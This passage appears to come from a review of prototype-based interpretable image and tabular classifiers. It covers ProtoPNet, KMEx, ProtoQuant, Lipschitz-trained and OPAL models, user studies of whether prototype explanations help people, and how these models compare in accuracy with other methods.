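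The 2025 study stacked four layers of prototypes and trained the model on handwritten digits, where it reached 98.05% accuracy. The first layer's prototypes decoded into clear digits. The third and fourth layers' prototypes decoded into blurs that were hard to tell apart.

The study then copied the blurry fourth-layer prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, froze them, and trained only the encoder, decoder and final weights. Accuracy stayed about the same, even when random numbers replaced the copied prototypes. The random prototypes decoded into sharp digits.

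$R_1$ pulls the latent vectors of real digits towards each prototype, and the decoder learns to turn vectors in that area back into digits. A prototype can therefore decode into a clear digit whatever numbers it holds. Its numbers get their meaning from the encoder and decoder, whereas the third number in an iris prototype is a petal length before training starts.

A sharp picture is also little help in working out how the prototype affects the classification. In the study, a network with four prototypes learned to tell 0 from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One prototype decoded into a clear 0. The twelve test images closest to it were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly. But when the study converted the final weights into percentages, this prototype counted 66% towards "not 0" and 34% towards "0".

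The score formula shows how this can happen. A split of 66 to 34 means that the two weights differ by about 0.66, the natural logarithm of 66/34. The prototype therefore adds 0.66 times its squared distance to the evidence for "0", and this contribution shrinks to zero as an image approaches the picture of a 0. The other three prototypes must make up for this, and evidently do. The preference for "not 0" is weak, since 50% would be no preference, but someone who saw only the picture would wrongly expect the prototype to favor "0".

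The final layer also leaves the positions of the prototypes largely open. If $c_j$ is the difference between the weights of two classes for prototype $j$, the difference between their scores is

$$\sum_j c_j\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2=\Big(\sum_j c_j\Big)\lVert z\rVert^2-2\Big(\sum_j c_j\,p_j\Big)\cdot z+\sum_j c_j\lVert p_j\rVert^2.$$

The prototypes affect the output only through one weighted sum and a constant. Many sets of prototypes, including very different ones, have the same sum and constant and so give the same answers, as different pairs of prototypes can in a linear classifier. This helps explain why random prototypes did so well.

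LVQ avoids the misleading 0 by giving each prototype a class label and assigning each input the label of its closest prototype. A network can use the same rule in latent space.

### Replacing the prototype with a piece of a photograph

Chen and colleagues introduced *ProtoPNet*, the first *part-prototype network*, in 2019. It compares parts of an image with parts of training images, and it has no decoder. It can explain a classification by showing, for example, that a bird's beak looks like a beak in a training image. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) found 1,032 papers from 2019 to 2024 that cite ProtoPNet.

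A base network first turns a photograph into a grid of vectors, for instance 7 by 7 vectors of 128 numbers, each describing one region. The prototypes are vectors of the same length. In the usual test on 200 bird species, each species has ten, which makes 2,000. ProtoPNet computes the distance $d$ between every region and every prototype and converts it into a similarity, which Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, give as

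$$s=\log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the result finite when $d=0$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, for example, the similarities are as follows.

| Distance $d$ | Similarity $s$ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0 | 9.21 |

Hoffmann and colleagues consider a similarity of 4 very high. In this example, only near-perfect matches, with a distance below about 0.02, reach it.

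For each prototype, ProtoPNet records the highest similarity among the 49 regions and where it occurred. The final layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds up the results to get a score for each class. If the highest similarity to a prototype of a cardinal's head is 4 and its weight for the cardinal class is 1, the prototype adds 4 points to the cardinal's score.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the base network and the prototypes so that regions of a bird lie close to prototypes of its own species and far from the others. The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the closest region from the training images of its class:

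$$p\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z}\lVert z-p\rVert,$$

where $Z$ contains the vectors of all those regions. The third stage refits the final layer.

After projection, each ProtoPNet prototype is the exact vector of one region of one training photograph, so a program can display that region. This works better than replacing prototypes with examples after training, which made Hofmann and Hammer's protein classifier much less accurate. ProtoPNet replaces the prototypes inside the model and then adapts the final layer to the change.

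The prototype matches a region's vector exactly, but the box drawn on the photograph does not contain all the pixels that affect that vector, because each layer of the base network combines neighbouring regions. Elhadri and colleagues list poor alignment between the box and the relevant pixels as an open problem, and it is particularly troublesome in medical images.

### Fitting prototypes to an existing network

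Both designs need specially trained networks, but *KMEx* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023, *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*) can start from an ordinary one. It removes the trained network's final layer and runs k-means separately on each class's latent vectors to get its prototypes. A new image gets the class of its closest prototype, and the training images closest to a prototype serve as pictures of it.

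On seven image datasets, most of them with five prototypes per class, KMEx's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. On CIFAR-10 it was 85.3%, compared with 85.6% for the original. The base network had evidently already gathered each class into a few clusters, so replacing the final step with a readable one barely changed accuracy. But this also limits what the prototypes explain, because the earlier layers separate the classes and KMEx leaves those layers unchanged.

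KMEx is also a new classifier, so its explanations apply to its own predictions rather than the original network's. The two can have nearly the same accuracy and still classify some images differently.

Gautam and colleagues also looked for prototypes that were never the closest one to any training image, like the dead units of vector quantization. KMEx had none. In a version of ProtoPNet that compared whole images, such prototypes made up 61% of the total for handwritten digits and about 70% for celebrity photographs. Duplicates could account for some of these, since only one of several identical prototypes counts as the closest. An unused prototype can still affect the result a little, because ProtoPNet adds up all the similarities. But a reader who assumes that every prototype is distinct and necessary will overestimate how many concepts the model uses.

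Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) apply vector quantization to parts of images in *ProtoQuant*. They freeze a trained network and learn a codebook of prototypes from the vectors it produces for image regions. They assign each vector to the prototype with the most similar direction, then move that prototype towards the vector. This stage doesn't use class labels.

A new final layer then turns the codebook into a classifier. At each region with vector $z$, prototype $c_m$ gets the share

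$$\frac{e^{\alpha\cos(z,c_m)}}{\sum_{m'}e^{\alpha\cos(z,c_{m'})}},$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $\alpha$ controls how much of the total goes to the best match. Each prototype keeps its highest share over all regions, and the class scores are sums of these shares with weights that can't be negative. Unlike the 0 in the digit study, a prototype therefore can't lower the score of a class by being present. Its pictures are the training regions closest to it, and they can come from several classes.

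On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ProtoQuant classified 77.9% of images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the network underneath it. Keeping the explanations short is harder. When Janusz and colleagues limited each bird species to its ten most heavily weighted prototypes, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, so a list of ten would leave out much of what the full model uses. Further training with only those ten raised accuracy to 86.1%, making the shorter model a better choice for someone who intends to read it.

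ProtoQuant is also more stable when an irrelevant part of the photograph changes. In one test, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%, while a ProtoQuant model's fell from 85.2% to 84.9%. The two used different base networks, which may account for part of the gap. The location of a prototype's best match still moved almost as much in ProtoQuant as in ProtoPNet, with scores of 20.3 and 24.0. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the way current methods locate prototypes in the image. If they are right, the classification is more stable than the boxes meant to explain it.

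### Does the picture show what the network compares?

ProtoPNet computes similarity between vectors, which may not match the similarity a reader sees between two pictures. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the network's explanations work only if regions that are similar for the network also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on the 200 bird species, using three base networks.

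For the first test, they took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and searched for a small change that would make a prototype match the wrong part of the bird. They limited the change to 8 steps per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but after the change it matched the stomach even more strongly. ProtoPNet still named the right species in the examples they show, so checking its answers would not have revealed the fault in its explanations.

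The best-matching prototypes were easy to move. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to move each of the top five on 200 photographs, and succeeded with at least one in 99.5% of the photographs for one base network and 93.0% for another.

Someone has to design such a change. The second test used ordinary JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces in them. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the images of 100 randomly chosen species and left those of the other 100 unchanged, as might happen if the photographs came from two sources. They trained ProtoPNet on the mixture and compared test images with and without the traces.

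| Base network | Accuracy with the same compression as in training | Accuracy on uncompressed images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The two columns differ only in the images of the compressed species. If those images make up half the test set, accuracy on those species must have fallen by 63 to 72 percentage points. The similarities to the prototypes also dropped sharply, although the photographs looked almost the same.

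The network had used the compression traces to narrow down the species. This wouldn't have been visible in the explanation, which showed a patch of a test bird next to a similar-looking patch of a training bird. Both patches contained the traces and the network's vectors for them were similar, so the explanation was correct about which patches matched, but it didn't show why.

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) presents a network that identifies bird species with 85% accuracy, although its explanations match the birds to prototypes taken from photographs of cars.

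In their survey of 45 papers, Elhadri and colleagues find the same difficulty in less extreme cases. A match doesn't show whether the shape, colour or texture of a patch was important. They conclude that part-prototype networks "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice". A language model could describe what two patches have in common, but the description would come from its own processing of the patches, not the network's. Changing one property of the image and recomputing the similarity is a better test because it uses the network's own calculation. If a red head still matches after someone turns it grey, the colour didn't matter much. The JPEG experiment did this for compression, but the method can only test properties that someone has thought of.

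Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks in general are known to be vulnerable to small perturbations and compression. They don't reject prototype explanations altogether, and they consider the problem less serious for birds, where people can often notice an absurd match. Someone reading a medical scan, however, may be hoping to learn from the network which patterns indicate a disease, and would then find it hard to notice that the network used traces left by the scanner.

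They also tried two remedies. One, *adversarial training*, shows the network deliberately altered images during training. It made the prototypes much harder to move to the wrong place but greatly reduced accuracy.

| Base network and training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Photographs where a prototype could be moved |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 75.8% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial | 56.3% | 34.0% |
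| ResNet-34, ordinary | 79.6% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-34, adversarial | 58.8% | 27.0% |

Compression was much easier to correct for. When the program compressed a random half of all the images during training, compression traces no longer indicated the species. Accuracy was 76% to 78% on uncompressed images and 75% to 77% on the mixed test set. The similarities became more stable, though not completely. This method works well for a known flaw, and a hospital could use it for known differences between its scanners.

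### Limiting how much the network can magnify a change

The head could match the stomach because a tiny change in the pixels caused a large change in latent space. The same sensitivity undermines the robustness guarantee of prototype classifiers, because in a deep network the guarantee applies to distances in latent space. If the guarantee covers latent changes smaller than 1, an invisible change to the photograph might still move its latent vector by 5.

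Khan and colleagues deal with this by limiting how much the network can stretch distances. A network is *Lipschitz continuous* with constant $L$ if the latent distance between two images is at most $L$ times their distance in pixels. If $L=10$ in the example, a pixel change smaller than 0.1 moves the latent vector by less than 1, and the class stays the same. In general, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ in latent space becomes a guarantee of $\varepsilon/L$ in pixels.

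A small $L$ does not by itself give a strong guarantee in pixels. Dividing all latent vectors by ten makes $L$ ten times smaller, but it also shrinks the gap between the prototypes' distances by the same factor, so the guarantee doesn't improve. A network that gives every image the same vector has $L=0$ but can't tell any images apart.

During training, the program adds random noise to each image $x$ to create a neighbour $y$, and penalises the network by

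$$\max\!\big(0,\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert^2-L^2\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the latent vector of $x$. The penalty is zero if the network stretches the distance between the two images by no more than $L$.

The prototypes in this model are images. Each one starts as a randomly chosen training image, which the network maps to a latent vector. Training then adjusts the prototype's pixels while the network stays fixed. Readers can therefore view the prototype directly, without a decoder or a search for a similar example.

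However, adversarial attacks on networks also work by adjusting pixels to move a latent vector, so a prototype might still look like its starting image after its latent vector has moved a long way. A strict limit on how much the network stretches distances would reduce this risk, but the trained networks didn't fully satisfy the limit that Khan and colleagues set.

| | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
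|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with ordinary training | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy with Lipschitz training | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Sampled pairs that the network stretched too far | 25% | 95% | 55% |

Even so, Lipschitz training worked well on digits. When an attack could change every pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the Lipschitz-trained prototype classifier was still right about 53% of the time, while the accuracy of all the models with ordinary training fell to nearly zero. The gains on photographs were smaller. In one test on CIFAR-10, Lipschitz training made no difference to the average change to an image needed to alter its predicted class.

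Khan and colleagues describe the robustness as measured rather than guaranteed because so many pairs exceeded the limit. Random noise is also a mild test, since an attacker can choose the direction in which the network stretches distances most. The results cover only whether the class changes, and a classifier could resist every small change and still match two birds because both are sitting on a branch.

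### Prototypes that don't store an example

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) sets its prototypes before training and never changes them, so they hold no information about the training data. The prototypes are *orthonormal*, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. For two classes with two prototypes each, they would be (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) for the first class, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) for the second, whether the data showed birds, cars or X-rays.

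The network learns to fit images to these fixed directions. It computes one number per prototype for every region of the image, then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1 within each region. A higher value for one prototype therefore leaves less for the others in that region. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest value and the region where it occurred.

Suppose the highest values for four prototypes are 0.8 and 0.5 for the first class, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. OPAL rescales this list to length 1 and compares it with one fixed direction per class, which gives equal weight to that class's prototypes. The cosine is 0.92 for the first class and 0.28 for the second, so OPAL assigns the image to the first class. That class's two prototypes contribute to its score in the ratio 8 to 5, and each contribution comes from one region that a program can display.

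This keeps prototypes from moving around during training or ending up as copies of each other. It also makes explicit what the random prototypes in the digit study suggested, that a latent prototype can work as a label whose meaning comes from the rest of the network. To find out what an OPAL prototype stands for, one has to look at the regions it picks out in many images, which is also how people interpret the units of ordinary networks. One prototype responds to the ears of Abyssinian cats, and another to the eyes of Maltese dogs.

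With five prototypes per class, OPAL matched or exceeded the plain network's accuracy in 39 of 45 comparisons. Removing the competition between prototypes raised accuracy slightly on two datasets, but the prototypes then overlapped more. The regions still show only where a prototype responds, and the design does not prevent it from responding to compression traces within the ear.

### What survives the move to latent space

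The methods differ in how closely the picture matches the vector that the model uses.

| Method | What the model stores | What the reader sees | Match between picture and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | A latent vector | The decoder's drawing of it | Depends on the decoder |
| ProtoPNet | The vector of one training region | That region | Exact for the vector, approximate for the box |
| KMEx | An average of latent vectors | The closest training images | Approximate |
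| ProtoQuant | A codebook vector | The closest training regions | Approximate |
| Lipschitz-trained classifier | An image | That image | Exact |
| OPAL | A fixed direction | Regions where its value is highest | No stored example to match |

Even an exact match doesn't restore the main advantage of a prototype in input space, that a reader can break its distance down into familiar features. In latent space, the comparison between two prototypes still splits exactly into one term per coordinate, but each coordinate is an activation instead of a measurement such as petal length, so a reader can't tell from the terms whether the beak or the compression mattered.

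One can still inspect the step from similarities to a class. ProtoPNet shows which training regions contributed to the answer and how many points each added, so the total can be recalculated by hand. A developer can use this to find and remove a prototype that shows only background. Inspection won't reveal whether a prototype that shows a sensible feature, such as a head, matches for some other reason. Finding that reason requires changing the image and running the network again.

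## Do prototypes help people, and what do they cost in accuracy?

A prototype model can help people but be less accurate than an unrestricted one, or be just as accurate but give explanations that help nobody. Researchers therefore need to test the explanations with people and compare the two models' accuracy on the same data.

### Can people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies for *HIVE*, each with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They compared two part-prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two methods that produce *heat maps*, GradCAM and BagNet. A heat map is a coloured overlay that marks the areas of an image that counted most. ProtoTree checks for one prototype at a time and follows a branch of a decision tree according to whether it finds a match. GradCAM explains an ordinary network, while BagNet is itself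 a network that adds up evidence from small regions.

In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with an explanation for the model's answer, and said how confident they were that the answer was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible answers and picked the answer they thought was correct. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people couldn't rely on what they knew about birds.

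| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. Guessing would give 25%. When the model was wrong, people using GradCAM's heat maps picked the correct species 26% of the time. The prototype networks were not given this harder test.

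Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust wrong answers, but people's scores varied so much that only GradCAM and ProtoTree clearly led them to accept wrong answers more often than the 50% expected from guessing. With ProtoPNet, people accepted right answers about 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so its explanations carried some information.

The studies also can't show that the explanations caused the trust, because nobody judged the same answers without them. People who generally trust computers might have accepted just as many wrong answers without explanations. However, a comparison group without explanations would have had no basis for judging the answers, because the species names were hidden.

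A wrong answer can look convincing when its explanation is accurate. If a network misclassifies a bird because its head looks like that of another species, an accurate explanation will show two similar heads. To spot the mistake, a person has to know which difference the network missed, and few people know birds that well.

People also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region. For ProtoTree, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with the network's own scores. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52. Kim and colleagues treat a negative value as agreement, presumably because rank 1 means most similar, but report that neither value is statistically significant. Their significance levels imply that each correlation was based on only about ten data points, too few to show whether people and the network agree.

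Even these results come from simplified explanations. The full decision tree has 511 decision points and takes up to ten steps to reach an answer. This overwhelmed people in pilot studies, so participants made only the last two decisions. The ProtoPNet version left out the scores and weights, but the studies using it still took 13.6 minutes on average, twice as long as those using GradCAM.

### Can people predict the model's answer?

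Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales and for hiding the similarity scores. They also objected to its rectangular boxes, which can include parts of the bird even when the network responded to the background. They instead outlined the area of strongest response, and gave online workers three separate tests on photographs of birds, cars, and cats and dogs.

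| Network | Prototype shows a relevant part | Prototype and matched region look similar | People guess the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |

People rated the prototypes themselves quite well, and thought almost all of TesNet's showed a part that was a good reason for naming the animal or car. But they saw a clear similarity between a prototype and its matched region less than half the time with every network. This fits the earlier evidence that similarity in latent space can differ from the similarity people see.

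The last column looks much better, but the task made the answer easy to find. People saw the ten strongest prototypes, each with a confidence level and a number for its class, and guessed which class the model had chosen. They could do this without looking at the pictures, by picking the class that appeared most often with high confidence. That would explain how they correctly guessed 96% of ProtoPNet's answers when only 40% of its matches looked similar. The result shows that people can follow the final addition of scores, but it is weak evidence that they understand the matches.

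Davoodi and colleagues also excluded every photograph for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's answer. This excluded most photographs for ProtoPool, since only 12% of its decisions on birds stayed the same with ten prototypes and 39% with a hundred. ProtoPool shares each prototype among several classes, which also makes the remaining explanations harder to follow.

A network can be accurate even when its prototypes are poor visual matches. With one prototype for each of seven kinds of cats and dogs, TesNet classified about 88% of images correctly, but the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. This is possible because the right prototype only has to be closer to the image than the other six.

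In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues asked 15 people to identify ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles and toasters, from their prototypes alone. People named the right class 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree. Yet only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's were judged useful by everyone. People can recognize a class from a few good prototypes, so a high score doesn't mean that most of the prototypes make sense.

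The same researchers trained ProtoPNet on artificial scenes made of cubes, spheres and other simple shapes. All the prototypes for one class showed background, but test accuracy was still high.

### Studies since 2025

*EPIC* (2025), which adds prototype explanations to already trained image networks, later repeated the main result of *HIVE*. In its user studies, people recognised correct predictions more often than chance but had trouble identifying wrong ones. When they saw explanations for the model's two leading classes, they could also tell better than chance which one it had chosen.

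*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the missing comparison with people who saw no explanation. It used a racing game with a computer-controlled car. One group of 25 people saw prototypes of the situations in which the car takes each action, and another group of 25 saw none. Both groups then had to anticipate what the car would do in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The prototypes helped people foresee failures without making them more confident overall. This is the most encouraging result here, but the groups were small, and a driving game is much easier to judge by eye than 200 species of birds.

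What a study can show depends heavily on the task. *DisParQ* (2026) showed 120 people a prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and asked which region, if any, the model had matched to the prototype. This directly tests whether people can identify the match, and they can't answer by counting class labels. *ProtoSSL* (2026) compares explanations of heart recordings only where both models gave the right diagnosis. This separates explanation quality from model accuracy, but it can't show whether a doctor would notice a mistake.

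Tests with experts usually involve few people. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025), five physicians ranked the similarity of brain recordings for 100 cases. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten sonographers to estimate the age of a pregnancy from images, using a model with prototype explanations. They varied in their trust, reliance and performance, so an average over all ten could hide that an explanation helps some and misleads others.

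### What readers of maps and LVQ models get

All these studies used prototypes from deep networks. For self-organizing maps and LVQ, the claim that people can read prototypes directly rests largely on argument and expert use. In *parHSOM*, for instance, Lane, Trawick and colleagues (2026) call maps explainable and trustworthy because they display data in two dimensions and use a simple distance measure. The steroid researchers' short list of hormones, an example of expert use, shows that specialists can learn something from a trained model, but not how often they would misread one.

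*Prototype-Based Learning for Healthcare* (Rana, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration program for Japanese health checkups. The team trained LVQ on blood tests, body measurements, medical history and lifestyle answers from the first checkups of 92,174 people at Kurashiki Central Hospital. A member of staff enters a person's values and chooses a disease. The program finds the closest healthy and diseased prototypes, then displays the person's measurements and habits beside those of simulated healthier and sicker versions of the same person.

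The program gives one invented older person a diabetes score of 91.4%. If this person adopted all the habits of the healthy prototype, the score would fall to about 47.0%. Interviews with doctors, psychologists and patients suggested that people rarely accept so many changes at once, so a planner proposes one change at a time, starting with the one that lowers the score most.

The score comes from the prototypes around the person. The program draws the smallest sphere around the person that contains prototypes of both classes, and calculates

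$$r(x)=\frac{\sum_{\text{diseased}}1/d(x,p)}{\sum_{\text{all}}1/d(x,p)},$$

where $d(x,p)$ is the distance to each prototype $p$ inside the sphere. With a diseased prototype at distance 1 and a healthy one at distance 3, the score is 75%. If the model had a second diseased prototype at distance 1, the score would be 86%, although nothing about the person had changed. A score of 91.4% therefore doesn't mean that 91 out of 100 such people have or will get diabetes.

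The advice is also less certain than it looks because Rana and colleagues used only each person's first checkup, so the training data don't show what happens when someone changes their habits. Healthy people may exercise more because they are healthy. A doctor can therefore read both prototypes correctly and still be wrong that copying one of them would lower the risk.

The readable format is more useful for examining mistakes. The model missed some people with diabetes whose HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was close to that of the healthy prototypes. A doctor can understand that error without knowing anything about LVQ. Rana and colleagues expect the comparison with an "ideal healthy self" to motivate people, but they didn't test this in the demonstration.

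### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that there is often no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. An explanation added to a finished model can only approximate it, so some explanations will be wrong. For important decisions, Rudin prefers models that people can understand from the start.

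Part of the argument is that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones when a table already contains meaningful features and has been carefully prepared. Another part is that many different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data. If this collection of models, called a *Rashomon set*, is large, it probably includes one that people can understand. The steroid data are a small example, since logistic regression did almost as well as LVQ when both used the same short list of hormones.

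*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) applies this idea to image classifiers. In its user study, people were given a model with 1,509 prototypes and asked to remove those that clearly focused on misleading patches. If many models are equally good, removing a few bad prototypes should not reduce accuracy much.

But a large set of accurate models only makes it likely that one of them is interpretable, and the size of the set depends on the data. The usual reply to Rudin is that photographs differ from tables because a single pixel means very little, so part of the model has to learn useful features first. Rudin accepts that images need this step and co-invented ProtoPNet, which keeps the neural network but makes the final comparison with prototypes readable.

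That comparison also limits what the model can express. ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype, so one wheel and four wheels can give the same score. Elhadri and colleagues point out that part-prototype networks generally can't count prototypes or represent how they are arranged. They consider weaker predictive performance one reason people still tend to choose black-box models.

### Accuracy on tables of measurements

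Rana and colleagues compared LVQ with the *Cox model*, a standard method in medicine that takes a weighted sum of the features. They measured the area under the ROC curve for each of 17 diseases.

| Disease | Cox model | LVQ |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.817 | 0.855 |
| Angina | 0.692 | 0.771 |
| High blood pressure | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| Cardiomyopathy | 0.880 | 0.800 |
| Subarachnoid haemorrhage | 0.830 | 0.710 |
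| Average of all 17 | 0.776 | 0.788 |

LVQ did better than the Cox model on 12 of the diseases, although the average difference is small and it did much worse on some of the others. This is good evidence that prototypes can compete with a common medical method on real data. The comparison doesn't test Rudin's claim, because people can read the weights of a Cox model too. A fair test would include neural networks and ensembles of decision trees.

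Lane and colleagues trained hierarchical maps to detect intrusions in five collections of network traffic. Their program starts with one small map and trains another on the items assigned to any unit whose error is too high. It labels the units at the end of each branch as normal or malicious. Accuracy was 96–98% on four of the collections and 91–92% on the fifth. The study compared a faster and a slower way of training the same kind of map, so it also doesn't show whether using prototypes lowers accuracy relative to other models.

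Accuracy also hides mistakes that matter to a security team. About 21% of the records in the largest collection were attacks, so labeling every record normal would be about 79% accurate. The maps were about 96% accurate on that collection but missed 13–14% of the attacks. On the collection where they were least accurate, they raised false alarms for 12–19% of normal traffic.

Data preparation also makes these prototypes harder to read. Lane and colleagues divided each record by its length as a vector, so a connection becomes identical to another with every value ten times as large. An analyst can undo rescaling applied to each feature, but not this rescaling, because a prototype that averages records with different divisors no longer shows how large any of them were.

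### Accuracy on images

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) trained three part-prototype networks on top of the same base network. In PIPNet, the newest of the three, each channel of the base network's output serves as a prototype, and training encourages each region of an image to belong to only one prototype. The animal photographs in the table had different backgrounds in training than in testing.

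| | ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 200 bird species | 70.2% | 67.3% | 74.0% |
| Accuracy on 196 car models | 82.6% | 83.3% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy on 10 kinds of animals | 90.0% | 89.9% | 91.4% |
| Prototypes active in an average bird photograph | 1,348 | 168 | 68 |

A prototype counts as active here if its similarity is more than a tenth of the highest similarity in that photograph. PIPNet was the most accurate on all three datasets and had by far the fewest active prototypes on birds. It also did best on a fourth task, predicting 49 visible attributes of animals. So within this family, a simpler explanation doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But 68 prototypes are still a lot to read, and in all three networks a single prototype tended to match several different parts of a bird across the test images.

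Removing ProtoPNet's supposed background prototypes lowered its accuracy on birds from 70.2% to 69.1%. Schlinge and colleagues take the drop as a sign that these prototypes mattered, but accuracy varied by at least as much between repeated training runs.

These scores can't show how much prototypes reduce accuracy, because the comparison doesn't include an unrestricted network. The earlier examples give a better idea, as KMEx stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original networks, while ProtoQuant lost 3 points on ImageNet. Training can matter more than either of these differences, since Schlinge and colleagues' scores for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on birds and cars were 5–10% below those in the original papers. To estimate the loss fairly, the models with and without prototypes therefore need the same base network and equally careful training.

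Kim and colleagues also asked people how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. On average, people would choose a model without explanations only if it was at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk one such as self-driving cars. The accuracy losses of KMEx and ProtoQuant are small by that standard. But these people had just accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw, so they may have been willing to give up accuracy for help that the explanations didn't give them.
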